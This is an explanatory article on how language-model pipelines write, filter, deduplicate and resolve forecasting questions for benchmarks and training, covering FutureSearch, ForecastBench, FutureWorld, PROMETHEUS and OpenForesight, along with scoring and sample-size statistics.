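# Automated generation and resolution of forecasting questions by language models

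## What a forecasting question consists of, and why models now write and settle them

A forecasting question consists of a question about an event whose outcome the forecaster cannot yet know, rules for deciding the answer, and a date by which it is decided. Forecasters answer with probabilities. Since the mid-2010s, people have written these questions by hand for forecasting platforms like Metaculus, where anyone may post a probability, and for prediction markets like Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet on the outcome and the price serves as the crowd's forecast. Language models now make forecasts too, and testing them takes more questions than people have managed to write. So language models now draft many of the questions, and other models look up the outcomes.

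In such a pipeline, the question writer is the model, or chain of models, that drafts a question from a seed such as a news article, company report or research paper. Verifiers each check the draft for one fault, such as ambiguity. The resolver is the model or group of models that decides the answer after the event.

### The parts of a question

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a typical question from April 2023, titled "Will Starship achieve liftoff before Monday, May 1st, 2023?" A background paragraph explains that SpaceX had received its launch license on April 14 and had called off an attempt on April 17 because of a frozen valve. The resolution criteria are the written rules for what counts as each answer. For this question, the answer is yes if the rocket leaves the pad intact and under its own power before 11:59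 pm Eastern Time on April 30. The question opened on April 17 and was due to close on April 30. Its resolution, the decision on which answer was right, came early, on April 20, when the rocket flew and made the answer yes.

The question's title alone would have been ambiguous. Someone could count an explosion that threw the vehicle off the pad as a liftoff, and May 1 begins at different times in Texas and Tokyo. The criteria resolve both ambiguities. They also make what happens after liftoff irrelevant, so the answer is yes even though Starship broke apart about four minutes into that flight.

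This example lacks an admissible source, the publication used to determine the answer. Most questions need one, though a question about a rocket launch on live television may not. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026) advises against "Will 2027 be especially hot?" and recommends asking whether NASA's GISTEMP temperature data will rank 2027 as the warmest year on record. Similarly, Metaculus discourages "When will the United States collapse?" and prefers a question about the country's score in a particular year's *Freedom in the World* report. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* also requires absolute dates, because someone who reads "in the next 100 years" a decade later may not know when the hundred years begin.

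A named source may also fail to publish the figure. Nobody can then decide the answer, so the platform annuls (cancels) the question. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which a US government shutdown halted the data collection a question depended on. Two other questions were themselves flawed because they relied on sources that did not publish the required data at all.

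Some forecasting questions are numeric or multiple-choice, but research has concentrated on yes/no questions, which made up about two thirds of those that Halawi and colleagues collected from five platforms.

### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually grade yes/no forecasts with the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. They average it over questions, and a lower score is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

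Suppose an event has true probability p. The expected score of a forecast f is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which equals p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term comes from the randomness of the event, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second term is zero only when f equals p, so a forecaster minimizes her expected score by reporting the probability she believes.

The base rate is the share of questions, or of past events of some kind, that come out yes. Bosse and colleagues put it at approximately 30% for yes/no questions on Metaculus. A forecaster who answered 30% every time would get a Brier score of 0.21, better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, without knowing anything about the individual events. A Brier score therefore means little without the base rate of its question set, and scores from different sets are hard to compare.

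That lazy forecaster would also be perfectly calibrated. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: events given 30% should happen 30% of the time. What the lazy forecaster lacks is any ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which Bosse and colleagues call refinement. To separate the two, they sort N forecasts into bins by stated probability. Bin k holds nₖ forecasts with mean fₖ, of which a share oₖ came true, and ō is the base rate of the whole set. Then:

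Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first sum is the calibration error, the second is refinement, and the last term depends only on the questions. In a comparison on the same questions, GPT-5 Mini had a slightly lower calibration error than GPT-5 (0.015 against 0.018), but a worse Brier score (0.155 against 0.149) because its refinement was lower.

### Why it takes so many questions

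A single yes/no question provides very little evidence of how well a person or machine forecasts. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. If the event happens, the first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.07 points (0.16 less 0.09). If it does not, the first forecaster's score is worse by 0.13 (0.49 less 0.36). The first forecaster's average advantage is therefore 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13, or 0.01 points per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.092. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.092/√n, so it takes roughly 320 questions for a gap of 0.01 to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual bar for statistical significance.

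Even 320 questions are too few for a reliable test, because the expected gap only just reaches the bar and the better forecaster would fall short of it in about half of all such tests. A four-in-five chance of clearing it takes about 660 questions. If one forecaster states the true chance p and the other is off by d, the expected gap reaches the bar at n = 1.96² × 4p(1 − p)/d² questions. Halving the error quadruples that number, so telling 70% from 65% takes about 1,290. *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, from FutureSearch, the forecasting company where Bosse and his coauthors work, similarly estimates that distinguishing a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions.

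Metaculus' 2023 simulation, *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, found a similar problem without assuming that every event is equally likely. It compared a perfect forecaster, who always states the true probability, with others whose forecasts contain random noise. With 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant in fewer than half the runs. In a tournament of 50 questions, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one about 24% of the time.

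All these figures hold only if the outcomes are independent. Ten questions about one ceasefire negotiation may all depend on a single meeting, in which case they provide little more information than one question. A large set also has to be varied, or it will provide less information than its size suggests.

### What the work costs people

The prediction contest that Astral Codex Ten and Metaculus run for 2027 pays $3,000 to the people who suggest its roughly 35 questions, or about $86 a question before any editing or settling. In the trial by Bosse and colleagues, a person working carefully with AI help took an average of 13 minutes to settle a question, and up to 55 minutes. At that average, their full set of 1,499 questions would have taken about 325 hours. Metaculus' *Question Writing* guidelines exclude any question likely to need more than about 15 minutes of staff effort, unless it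 is important enough. This limits the workload but rules out some questions that are worth asking.

Careful human work also fails fairly often. Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse and colleagues. That rate excludes questions that were settled wrongly, which stay in the set as label noise and distort scores without anyone noticing.

Researchers can collect existing questions instead of writing new ones, but few are suitable for testing a model. Halawi and colleagues gathered 48,754 questions from five platforms, covering 2015 to 2024. Many were ill-defined, overly personal or of interest to almost nobody. Filtering the set and keeping only yes/no questions left 5,516. Only 914 of these could serve as a test, because a question settled before a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end, may test only memory.

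### From human-written to model-written questions

The early datasets relied on people to write the questions. Crowdworkers wrote those in ForecastQA (2021) from news articles, and Autocast (2022) compiled its questions from forecasting competitions. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) combined questions from markets and platforms with others that a program produces by filling a fixed template from a data series, such as whether protests in Niger will increase by at least 10%. Templates can produce any number of questions but only a few kinds, and researchers have since turned to language models that write questions from free text. FutureSearch, for example, used them to produce 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025.

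Forecasting questions can be live or back-generated. A model writes a live question before the outcome exists, so the answer cannot have leaked into training data. However, the answer often takes months to arrive, and the forecasters being tested may be out of date by then. A model writes a back-generated question from a text that already contains the answer, such as a report of the event, and the question goes to a forecaster whose knowledge cutoff predates the outcome. The answer is available immediately, and newspaper archives can supply tens of thousands of such questions.

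Back-generated questions are part of a wider practice called backtesting, in which a forecaster given only past information predicts events that have since happened. Halawi and colleagues chose a simulated date for each forecast and retrieved only news articles from before it. Karger and colleagues object that models' published cutoff dates are estimates, that later rounds of training may add newer facts, and that any fixed set of questions becomes useless once new models have trained on later text. Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus' own analyses and some 80 outside sources, cites a measured gap of 52% in Brier score when researchers asked models to pretend ignorance. It recommends backtests with a strict cutoff for developing a machine forecaster, but does not accept backtests as proof that one equals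 the best human forecasters.

Forecasting questions are used for evaluation and training. Evaluation ranks forecasters, and a thousand clean questions may be enough. In training, a model makes forecasts, the outcomes determine its reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model toward forecasts that score better. This takes far more questions, and few developers can wait for that many questions about future events to resolve, so training sets such as OpenForesight consist of back-generated questions. Training can improve forecasts substantially. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, Foresight-32B, which the company Lightning Rod trained on past events, scored 0.179 (lower is better) on Metaculus questions held out of training, while the much larger Qwen3-235B scored 0.211 with prompting alone.

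### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

Forecasting research needs more and harder questions largely because AI forecasters have improved. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first machine to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

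Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the human forecasts in the comparison come from a single engagement in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the comparison, but the institute lists the same caveat and planned a new human round for the fall. A more awkward problem, raised in *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price along with each market question. Of the forecasters with enough settled questions to test, 442 did worse than that price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. A high rank on those questions may therefore owe a good deal to submitting the price unchanged.

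Live competition against people avoids the frozen baseline. The Hindustan Times reported that on September 5 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours on it. Because the Cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, Metaculus' separate contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best automated forecasters, or bots, is a stronger test. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots trailed by 20.03 points per question. In Metaculus' analysis of spring 2026 they trailed by 1.25 points over 99 shared questions, with a 95% interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935), although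 four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

The best machine and human forecasters now perform too similarly for a hundred questions to rank them. If the second forecaster in the earlier example were off by only two percentage points, ranking the two would take about 8,000 questions by the same formula. Questions that any competent forecaster answers at 98% would hardly help, because their forecasts would barely differ.

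Developers also want types of questions on which models have not been shown to match human forecasters. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten listed several in November 2026: conditional questions (if one party wins the election, how likely is a market crash?), causal questions, forecasts of AI progress, and forecasts over decades. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would, within the year, solve a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics.

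## Writing questions about events that have not happened yet

The writer of a question about the future has to find an event that is still undecided, that will be settled by the deadline, and whose outcome some source will report. A language model working from memory does this badly, because its knowledge of current events ends at its cutoff. Bosse and colleagues therefore gave their models access to the live web at each stage of drafting and checking. Their system wrote its questions between September 27 and October 2, 2025, for resolution between October 15 and December 31.

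### From seeds to rough questions

The system started from 2,500 seeds. Of these, 1,800 were news articles from the previous two weeks, found through GDELT, a project that tracks news and events worldwide. Another 200 came from Media Cloud, a similar collection. The remaining 500, one for each company in the S&P 500 stock index, were explanations of long-term revenue forecasts from a stock-picking tool. Bosse and colleagues found that without seeds, models repeat themselves and propose topics that are too broad for a precise question or unconnected to current events.

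A web-research agent, which is a model that alternates between reasoning and actions such as searching or opening a page, then read each seed and proposed up to seven rough questions. A rough question has a clear subject but is too vague to settle. Suppose the seed is a report from late September 2025 that a team from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has arrived in Pakistan to review the country's loan program. The agent might propose "Will Pakistan get its next IMF payment this year?" (This seed and the intermediate steps below are an illustration, but the finished question is one of the 1,499.)

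Search matters most at this point. In earlier experiments without it, models wrote questions that sounded plausible but made no sense at the time. One was whether a space mission would take place by the end of 2025, when it had already been moved to 2026. The models also invented resolution sources. Neither fault is visible in a question's wording, and by the time a verifier catches one, the system has already spent resources refining the draft. In the Pakistan case, a search would show which review comes next, who has to approve it and whether they have already done so.

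Bosse and colleagues also limited which questions the agent could propose. The answer had to be available by December 31, which excluded many statistics about December. A good forecast had to lie between 5% and 95%, and two good forecasters had to be able to differ by 20 percentage points. The agent also could not propose questions that a forecaster could answer by looking up a market price. The 2,500 seeds yielded 14,073 rough questions, or between five and six per seed.

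### Refining the draft

Another web-research agent turned each rough question into a title, a background section and resolution criteria. Most of its instructions covered common flaws in questions. It had to define every important term, and if a term was hard to define, it could ask about something easier to observe. For example, instead of asking whether China and Taiwan will go to war, it could ask whether either will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. Such a substitute can miss the event of interest, since a naval blockade might count as war even if no missiles are fired.

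The agent could name a recurring publication as the source, but not a one-off report that a consultancy might not publish. For an event as prominent as the death of the Dalai Lama, "credible reporting" was a sufficient source. Every question needed a start date and a deadline, normally with a time zone, and had to be one that a person could resolve in about ten minutes.

The finished title for Pakistan names the loan program, the Extended Fund Facility, and specifies that a yes requires the IMF's Executive Board both to complete the program's second review and to approve a payment. It also gives the first and last eligible dates, October 15 and December 31, 2025, and the time zone. It is much clumsier than the rough version, but each addition removes a possible dispute. For example, IMF staff and a government usually announce an agreement weeks before the Board votes, and newspapers may report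 that as the deal, but under this title only the Board's decision counts.

The agent could also move numerical thresholds to where the outcome was most uncertain, ideally to a probability between 30% and 70%. This explains oddly specific questions, such as whether coal's share of US electricity generation in October would be at least 16.00%. Uncertain questions are noisier than lopsided ones. By the formula in the previous section, an error of ten percentage points becomes statistically significant after about 384 questions if the true chance is 50%, but after only 73 if it is 95%. The argument for uncertain questions is that competent forecasters can easily miss by ten points in the middle of the range but seldom do on a near-certainty.

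### Four verifiers

Four verifiers, each a separate web-research agent, then examined every refined question:

| What the verifier judges | Possible ratings | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Would more research and better judgment improve the forecast? | bad, meh, good, great | great |
| Do the criteria give an unambiguous answer? | bad, meh, good, great | great |
| Could an agent settle the question by itself? | very certainly no, probably no, probably yes, very certainly yes | very certainly yes (over 95%) |
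| How likely is the event? | 0 to 100% | none in the end |

The verifier that checked whether a question could be resolved automatically had to open the named source and report its current value. If it could not read a page in October, an agent with the same tools would probably be unable to read it in January. For the Pakistan question, the verifier could look for the IMF's announcement of the previous review. The forecasting verifier was meant to remove near-certain questions, but it found so few that Bosse and colleagues kept them.

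These checks and the removal of duplicates that followed left 1,499 of the 14,073 questions, or about 11%. The design rests on the assumption that a model can recognize a good question more reliably than it can write one. If so, it makes sense to generate many more questions than needed and filter them strictly, since wrongly rejecting a good one wastes only computing time. Even so, human forecasters later judged 8% of a sample of the remaining questions ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

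### Removing duplicates

Two thousand news articles from the same two weeks will cover many of the same events, so the system next looked for duplicate questions. It converted each question's title and description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The DBSCAN algorithm then grouped questions with a similarity of at least 0.85. DBSCAN chains neighbors together, so if A is close to B and B is close to C, all three end up in one group even if A and C fall below the threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, therefore decided which questions in each group were true duplicates.

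The model check is necessary because similarly worded questions can have different answers. Like the Pakistan question, another of the 1,499 questions asks whether the IMF Board will complete a review in the same period, but it concerns the fifth review of *Sri Lanka's* Extended Fund Facility. The wording is so similar that the two could easily be grouped together, and a filter that deleted everything above a similarity threshold might have discarded one of them.

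To check for duplicates among the 1,499 remaining questions, Bosse and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare 15 random pairs from each of twelve topics. It found no duplicates among the 180 pairs and rated 70% of the pairs as completely different.

Checking 15 random pairs of questions is a weak test for duplicates. The largest topic contains 337 questions, or 56,616 possible pairs. If 20 of those pairs were duplicates, a random draw of 15 pairs would include one only about 0.5% of the time. Comparing each question with its nearest neighbors would be far more likely to find any remaining duplicates.

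### Topics, and questions that depend on the same event

Questions about regulation and policy made up 22.5% of the final set, followed by US government (12.6%), economics and markets (11.7%), international security (11.2%) and court cases (10.0%). Diplomacy over the war in Gaza accounted for 8.1% and Iran's nuclear program for 4.1%. The rest covered sports, hurricanes, space launches, the COP30 climate conference and elections. Science and technology questions were less common, which Bosse and colleagues attribute to using news articles as seeds.

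Distinct questions can depend on the same event. The set includes one question on whether Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket will lift off on its second orbital mission in the period, and another on whether it will launch NASA's ESCAPADE mission. ESCAPADE was the payload on that second flight, so one launch settled both questions. The five election questions that Bosse and colleagues give as examples all concern either the state election in Bihar or local elections in Kerala.

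Such overlap reduces the information that a set of questions provides. If questions come in groups of m, and the difference between two forecasters' scores has a correlation of ρ within each group, then n questions provide roughly as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, both chosen only for illustration, 1,499 questions are equivalent to about 680 independent ones. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* describes the 299 questions in FutureSearch's previous benchmark as "easy, correlated".

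### Templates filled from data series

Karger and colleagues avoid most of this work for ForecastBench's dataset questions by having a program fill in fixed templates. One template produces questions about whether the daily average temperature at Abbeville, in northern France, will be higher on a given future date than on the day forecasts are due. The data come from five collections, which cover armed conflict and protests, weather and economic statistics, US economic indicators, Wikipedia, and financial markets.

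The program asks each question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. In 2024 the bank held 4,207 dataset questions, of which 3,150 came from the conflict database. Karger and colleagues therefore drew equal numbers from each source for every round of 1,000 questions, and spread them across subjects. Half of each round was pairs of questions, for which forecasters had to give the probability of every combination of outcomes. Pairing produces millions of possible questions and tests whether forecasters understand how events are related, but it adds no new events.

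Filling in templates automatically can produce questions with obvious answers. For forecasts due on July 21, 2024, one of the Abbeville dates was January 17, 2025, and a January day in France is almost certain to be colder than a July one. Long horizons also delay resolution, and the ten-year answers will not arrive until 2034. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far are disproportionately dataset questions with the shortest horizons.

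Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, still describes ForecastBench as a mix of dataset and market questions. The market questions vary more in form than templated ones, but according to *FutureSim* (2026), they cover relatively few events and concentrate on sports, cryptocurrency, US politics and entertainment.

### Daily questions for training

Training needs a steady supply of questions that can be resolved quickly. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates questions each evening about events due to be decided the next day. Programs collect data from 72 websites and use rules or templates to produce yes/no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on April 18 will be 84–85°F. A language model then removes questions that are unverifiable, unimportant or unsafe to publish, leaving about 2,047 a day.

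The system reduces these to 500. It first sorts them into domains by keyword and divides the 500 places among the domains as evenly as the supply of questions allows. Within each domain, the K-means algorithm divides the embeddings into as many groups as there are places, and the system draws one question from each group. This always fills the quota, but if a domain has 50 places and only 20 distinct events, some events will appear more than once. FutureSearch's method instead removes every question the checking model flags as a duplicate, so nobody knows in advance how many will be left.

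Forecasters receive the questions at 20:00, and at 20:30 the next day separate programs for the different sources look up the answers. Over five days, the programs could not retrieve answers to an average of 35.65% of questions, because a website had not yet published the answer or the event had been postponed or canceled. Han and colleagues discard these questions, which leaves about 320 a day. The remaining set is less representative because it favors websites that publish on time and events that happen on schedule. For a smaller daily benchmark, they wait an extra day before looking up the answers, which recovers some of the missing ones.

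In *Evolving with Open Worlds*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) combine templates with free drafting. PROMETHEUS, the question writer in their forecasting system EvoForesight, goes through 125 websites a day and writes questions about the following day. Programs fill templates from public calendars, schedules and data feeds. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also reads the websites, follows promising links and drafts questions about scheduled events and developing stories. The target is 50 questions a day, but the agent has instructions to write fewer rather than pad the batch.

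PROMETHEUS detects duplicate questions by giving each draft an identifier built from the event, the outcome in question, the answer format and the time limits. It drops any draft whose identifier is already in the question bank. When drafts in the same batch share an identifier but contradict each other in their details, it discards all of them. This method catches differently worded versions of one question if the agent labels the event the same way each time. The system then keeps at most two questions per event and favors the domains and sources it has used least.

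### Making questions harder

Chen and colleagues also steer PROMETHEUS toward questions that their forecaster tends to get wrong. In their example, the system generates questions from the official start list for the women's 77 kg weightlifting final at the 2026 Asian Games. Without steering, it generated a question about who would win, although one lifter's declared total was 10 kg higher than anyone else's. Steering led it to generate a question about the winner's total in kilograms instead.

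When Chen and colleagues tested the same forecaster on steered questions, its accuracy fell from 60% to 53%. Its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, which suggests the questions were harder and not just more random.

In another example, the unsteered system generated a question about which of three bands Delhi's air quality index would fall into, and the steered system generated one about the exact value. Chen and colleagues considered the band nearly certain to be 101–200. But one of the seven previous readings was 78, so the first question may have been somewhat harder than they thought. An exact value is always harder to predict than a band, though that alone does not make it a better test of judgment.

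### Making sure the answer is still open

Dataset questions in ForecastBench have the simplest guarantee that the answer cannot exist yet, because they ask for a figure on a date after forecasts are due. FutureWorld also uses dates, but it must rely on each website's indication of when the outcome will be known.

PROMETHEUS applies an explicit time filter. Let t_cut be the time when the system creates the question, t_dl the deadline for forecasts, t_res the expected time of the answer and H the permitted wait, here 24 hours. A question stays only if

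t_cut < t_dl and t_cut < t_res ≤ t_cut + H.

The program checks these times but does not look for the outcome. The template or agent that wrote the question must ensure that the answer is still unknown, and a wrong date can pass the filter. The conditions also allow a forecast deadline after the answer is expected, so forecasts must be collected promptly.

FutureSearch relied on its agents' research and on the start date in each question. Although that date was about two weeks after the agents finished writing, the forecasters gathered their evidence between October 21 and 27, starting almost a week after the period opened. One question asked whether the US government would shut down for at least five consecutive days between October 15 and December 31. A shutdown that began on October 1 was still going on October 21, so the answer was already yes, unless the criteria excluded shutdowns already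 under way. A pipeline can avoid this problem by collecting forecasts before the period opens. Alternatively, the resolver can record when the deciding event happened, and the evaluator can drop any forecast made after it.

Writing these questions is harder when the writer works after the forecast date. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) presents 287 questions written as of July 1, 2026. One agent looked for upcoming events in news and calendars published before that date, and another checked that each question was still open then. Even so, some questions were written with the outcomes visible. Writers working before the events happen can get dates wrong, but they cannot choose questions based on known outcomes. They can also adopt the paper's use of release calendars, which list when a figure will appear and where to find it.

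### Choosing a design

| | FutureSearch | ForecastBench dataset questions | FutureWorld | PROMETHEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | News and company forecasts | Five data collections | 72 websites | 125 websites |
| Output | 1,499 in one batch | Part of 1,000 every two weeks | 500 a day | Target of 50 a day |
| Wait for answers | Up to three months | One week to ten years | One day | One day |
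| Who finds the answer | Web-research agents | A program reading the series | Programs for each source | An agent searching the web |

FutureSearch's design is the best of the four for testing whether a forecaster can research and judge unfamiliar events over weeks or months. It can generate questions about a court case, a treaty or a drug approval without a prewritten template. It is also the most expensive. It uses one agent run per seed, one per refinement and four per check, for a total of about 73,000 runs, or 49 for every question that survived. FutureSearch acknowledges the expense but considers it far less than the cost of forecasting the questions at an expert level.

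Waiting for events also makes it harder to test models released in the meantime. Gemini 3 Pro came out near the end of the question period, so Bosse and colleagues could test it only on research that GPT-5 had gathered in October. FutureSearch has released 1,417 questions with criteria, answers and an explanation of each resolution, which others can use without running the pipeline themselves.

Templates suit a benchmark that has to run for years with little money and few disputes, because the program can generate more questions at almost no cost and resolving each one only requires looking up a number. But the questions are narrow. A forecaster may do well on them by extrapolating a series, which is little evidence of how it would handle a question about a ceasefire negotiation. The outcomes of questions drawn from the same series, or from related series such as share prices, can also be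 correlated.

FutureWorld is better suited to training. It produces about 320 usable questions a day, so in five days it produces as many as the entire FutureSearch set contains. Questions that are too simple for a ranking can also still be useful for training, provided that they vary enough and their answers are correct. But a model trained only on next-day questions mainly practices finding the latest information, and gets little practice at longer-term forecasts, such as how far a government's plans will slip over three months.

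PROMETHEUS suits frequent tests of a system under development, where the aim is to find weaknesses quickly. Free drafting makes its questions more varied than templates alone would, and the limit of two questions per event reduces correlation. However, it produces so few questions a day, with such variable results, that Chen and colleagues average over several days to rank forecasters. It would also be too lax for a permanent public benchmark, because it requires less of each question than FutureSearch does. A source and resolution rules are optional, and the resolver may skip a question whose answer it cannot find.

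## Writing questions from articles that already contain the answer

On July 17, 2025, a Guardian live blog reported that Ukraine's parliament had confirmed Yulia Svyrydenko as prime minister. A language model can use that page to write a question asking who will become Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, along with its answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* to explain how they built OpenForesight, a training set of 52,183 questions generated this way. They didn't have to wait for the events or use a separate resolver to look up the outcomes.

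However, any fault in the article carries over to the question or its answer. If the article gets a name wrong, the answer is wrong too. If it reports an event two months late, the question carries a date by which the answer was already public. If it reports a plan, the answer records only what was planned. The question writer also sees the outcome while drafting, unlike FutureSearch's writers, so the wording can reveal the answer.

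### Two earlier pipelines

In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) built Daily Oracle, a benchmark that adds questions from the news every day. They analyzed 16,783 yes/no and 14,727 multiple-choice questions written from articles published between 2020 and 2024. For each day they took six articles, three at random and three on prominent topics. They had a model summarize each article, keeping only events that were new on the day of publication, and dropped articles that had none. This let them use the publication date as the resolution date.

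A stronger model then wrote two yes/no and two multiple-choice questions per article. To keep the set balanced, Dai and colleagues instructed it to write one yes/no question with the answer yes and one with the answer no. This sometimes produces odd wording, such as a question about whether the key witness at a New York trial would be "someone other than Michael Cohen". For each multiple-choice question, the model also wrote three wrong options, which may be less plausible than the correct one.

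Finally, a model scored each question from 0 to 2 on seven principles, including that the answer is correct, that nobody could have known it before publication, and that the text does not reveal it. A question needed 13 of the 14 points, so a zero on any principle meant rejection. When four people scored a sample of 60 questions, the model's decision to accept or reject matched their consensus in 85% of cases. But the people agreed only modestly with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

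One question that passed, based on an article from February 2024, asks how many US states the total eclipse that April will cross. Astronomers had known the answer for decades, but using the article's publication date as the resolution date makes it look as though the answer only became known that February.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) found that some articles contradicted each other. One article might describe Joe Biden as a candidate in the 2024 election and a later one might report his withdrawal, so questions drafted from the two would have incompatible answers. To avoid this, they removed older articles that mentioned many of the same people, places and organizations as newer ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted 832 rough questions from 1,019 articles published in July and August 2024, and 221 remained after checking and rephrasing.

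Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o replace one or two elements of each question, both to enlarge this small set and to offset the bias of news toward events that happened. For example, a question about a Tesla software upgrade in China became one about a Ford upgrade in the United States. The set grew to 4,763 questions. An article about Tesla cannot settle a question about Ford, so they needed a resolver and used a web-searching model from Perplexity. They discarded questions that the model could not settle or where its answer contradicted the source article, which left 2,621. In their tests, fewer than 5% of the model's answers were wrong.

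### How OpenForesight was made

Chandak and colleagues ask for a short free-text answer, which another model compares with the correct one. This avoids having to invent wrong options or write questions so that the answer is no. The format also suits training because a model can rarely guess an answer such as a prime minister's name by luck. On a yes/no question, a model that reasons badly is still right about half the time, and training then reinforces the bad reasoning.

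Their articles come from a news archive kept by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that collects web pages. The archive's monthly snapshots do not change afterward. A search engine with a date limit is more likely to leak later information, because publishers update old pages and search rankings can reflect later events. However, Reuters, the Associated Press and many other outlets block Common Crawl's crawler, so the 248,321 training articles, published between June 2023 and April 2025, come from only five outlets. Forbes supplied 44% and the Hindustan Times 32%, followed by the Irish Times, Deutsche Welle and CNN.

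DeepSeek-v3, an open-weight model, drafted three questions per article. Each draft had a title, a short background and resolution criteria that named a source, a date and the form of the answer. The answer had to be at most three words long, appear word for word in the article and not be a number. The background had to give a start date some days or weeks before publication and omit everything that happened after that date.

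Meta's Llama-4-Maverick then checked each draft against the article. It rejected questions that the article did not settle beyond dispute, that could have several right answers, or that were in the past tense. If more than one question from an article passed, it chose the one whose outcome mattered to the most people. It then rewrote passages that gave away the answer. Simple programs and filters handled the remaining steps.

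| Stage | Questions left | Share of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting three questions per article | 744,963 | 100% |
| Checking them against the article | 295,274 | 40% |
| Choosing the best one per article | 157,260 | 21% |
| Removing answer leakage | 150,500 | 20% |
| Filtering by type of answer | 62,279 | 8% |
| Keeping only those resolving after January 1, 2024 | 52,183 | 7% |

Most drafts that failed the check against the article failed because the article did not clearly settle the question. After this check, about 63% of articles still had a usable question. The filter by answer type, which removes numeric answers, then cut the remaining set by 59%. This is surprising because the published instructions for both the writer and the checker already forbid numeric answers. Either the models often ignored the rule or Chandak and colleagues added it after most of the drafting. Anyone who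 copies the pipeline should enforce such rules with a program rather than rely on the prompt.

When choosing the best question, Llama-4-Maverick picked the first draft 43.6% of the time and the third only 26.7%. Chandak and colleagues infer that the writer's earlier drafts are better, but Llama-4-Maverick may instead be biased toward the question that appears first. Shuffling the drafts before the choice would distinguish the two explanations.

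The cut is at January 2024 because the forecaster's knowledge cutoff is uncertain. Chandak and colleagues mainly trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that Alibaba released in April 2025 without an official cutoff. When prompted for one, the model usually outputs October 2023 or June 2024. Some training questions may therefore concern events already covered in the data Alibaba trained it on. Chandak and colleagues accept this overlap for training but not for testing.

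People's names make up about 45% of the answers, and places make up another 20%. The training set cost about $2,200 to produce, or roughly four cents a question, which is a tiny fraction of what the 2027 contest pays people.

### What the 95% check establishes

To test the finished set, Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, a larger model in the same family, each question with its source article. It answered 95% correctly. Dai and colleagues ran a similar test on Daily Oracle, where the best model answered around 90% correctly.

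With a score of 95%, the model disagrees with the recorded answer on about 2,600 questions. Some of these disagreements are presumably the model's reading errors, so the score does not translate directly into an error rate for the recorded answers. The score is good evidence that the answers match the articles, but a question would also pass if the article were wrong, if the event had happened months earlier, or if the question contained its own answer.

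Questions about plans also pass. The training-set samples that Chandak and colleagues print include one question about which country will host the COP30 climate conference in November 2025 and another about which African country will host that month's G20 summit. The training articles end in April 2025, so they can only have reported where the meetings were due to take place. The recorded answers, Brazil and South Africa, were correct. But the hosts were already public, so a forecaster had little to predict, and if either meeting had moved, the recorded answer would have been wrong.

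### Keeping the answer out of the question

Answer leakage is wording in the question, background or criteria that gives the answer away. Chandak and colleagues repeatedly told the question-writing model to avoid it, partly in capital letters, but over 40% of the questions chosen as the best from their articles still contained the exact answer. One likely cause is that, when describing the form the answer should take, the model adds an example and uses the answer itself.

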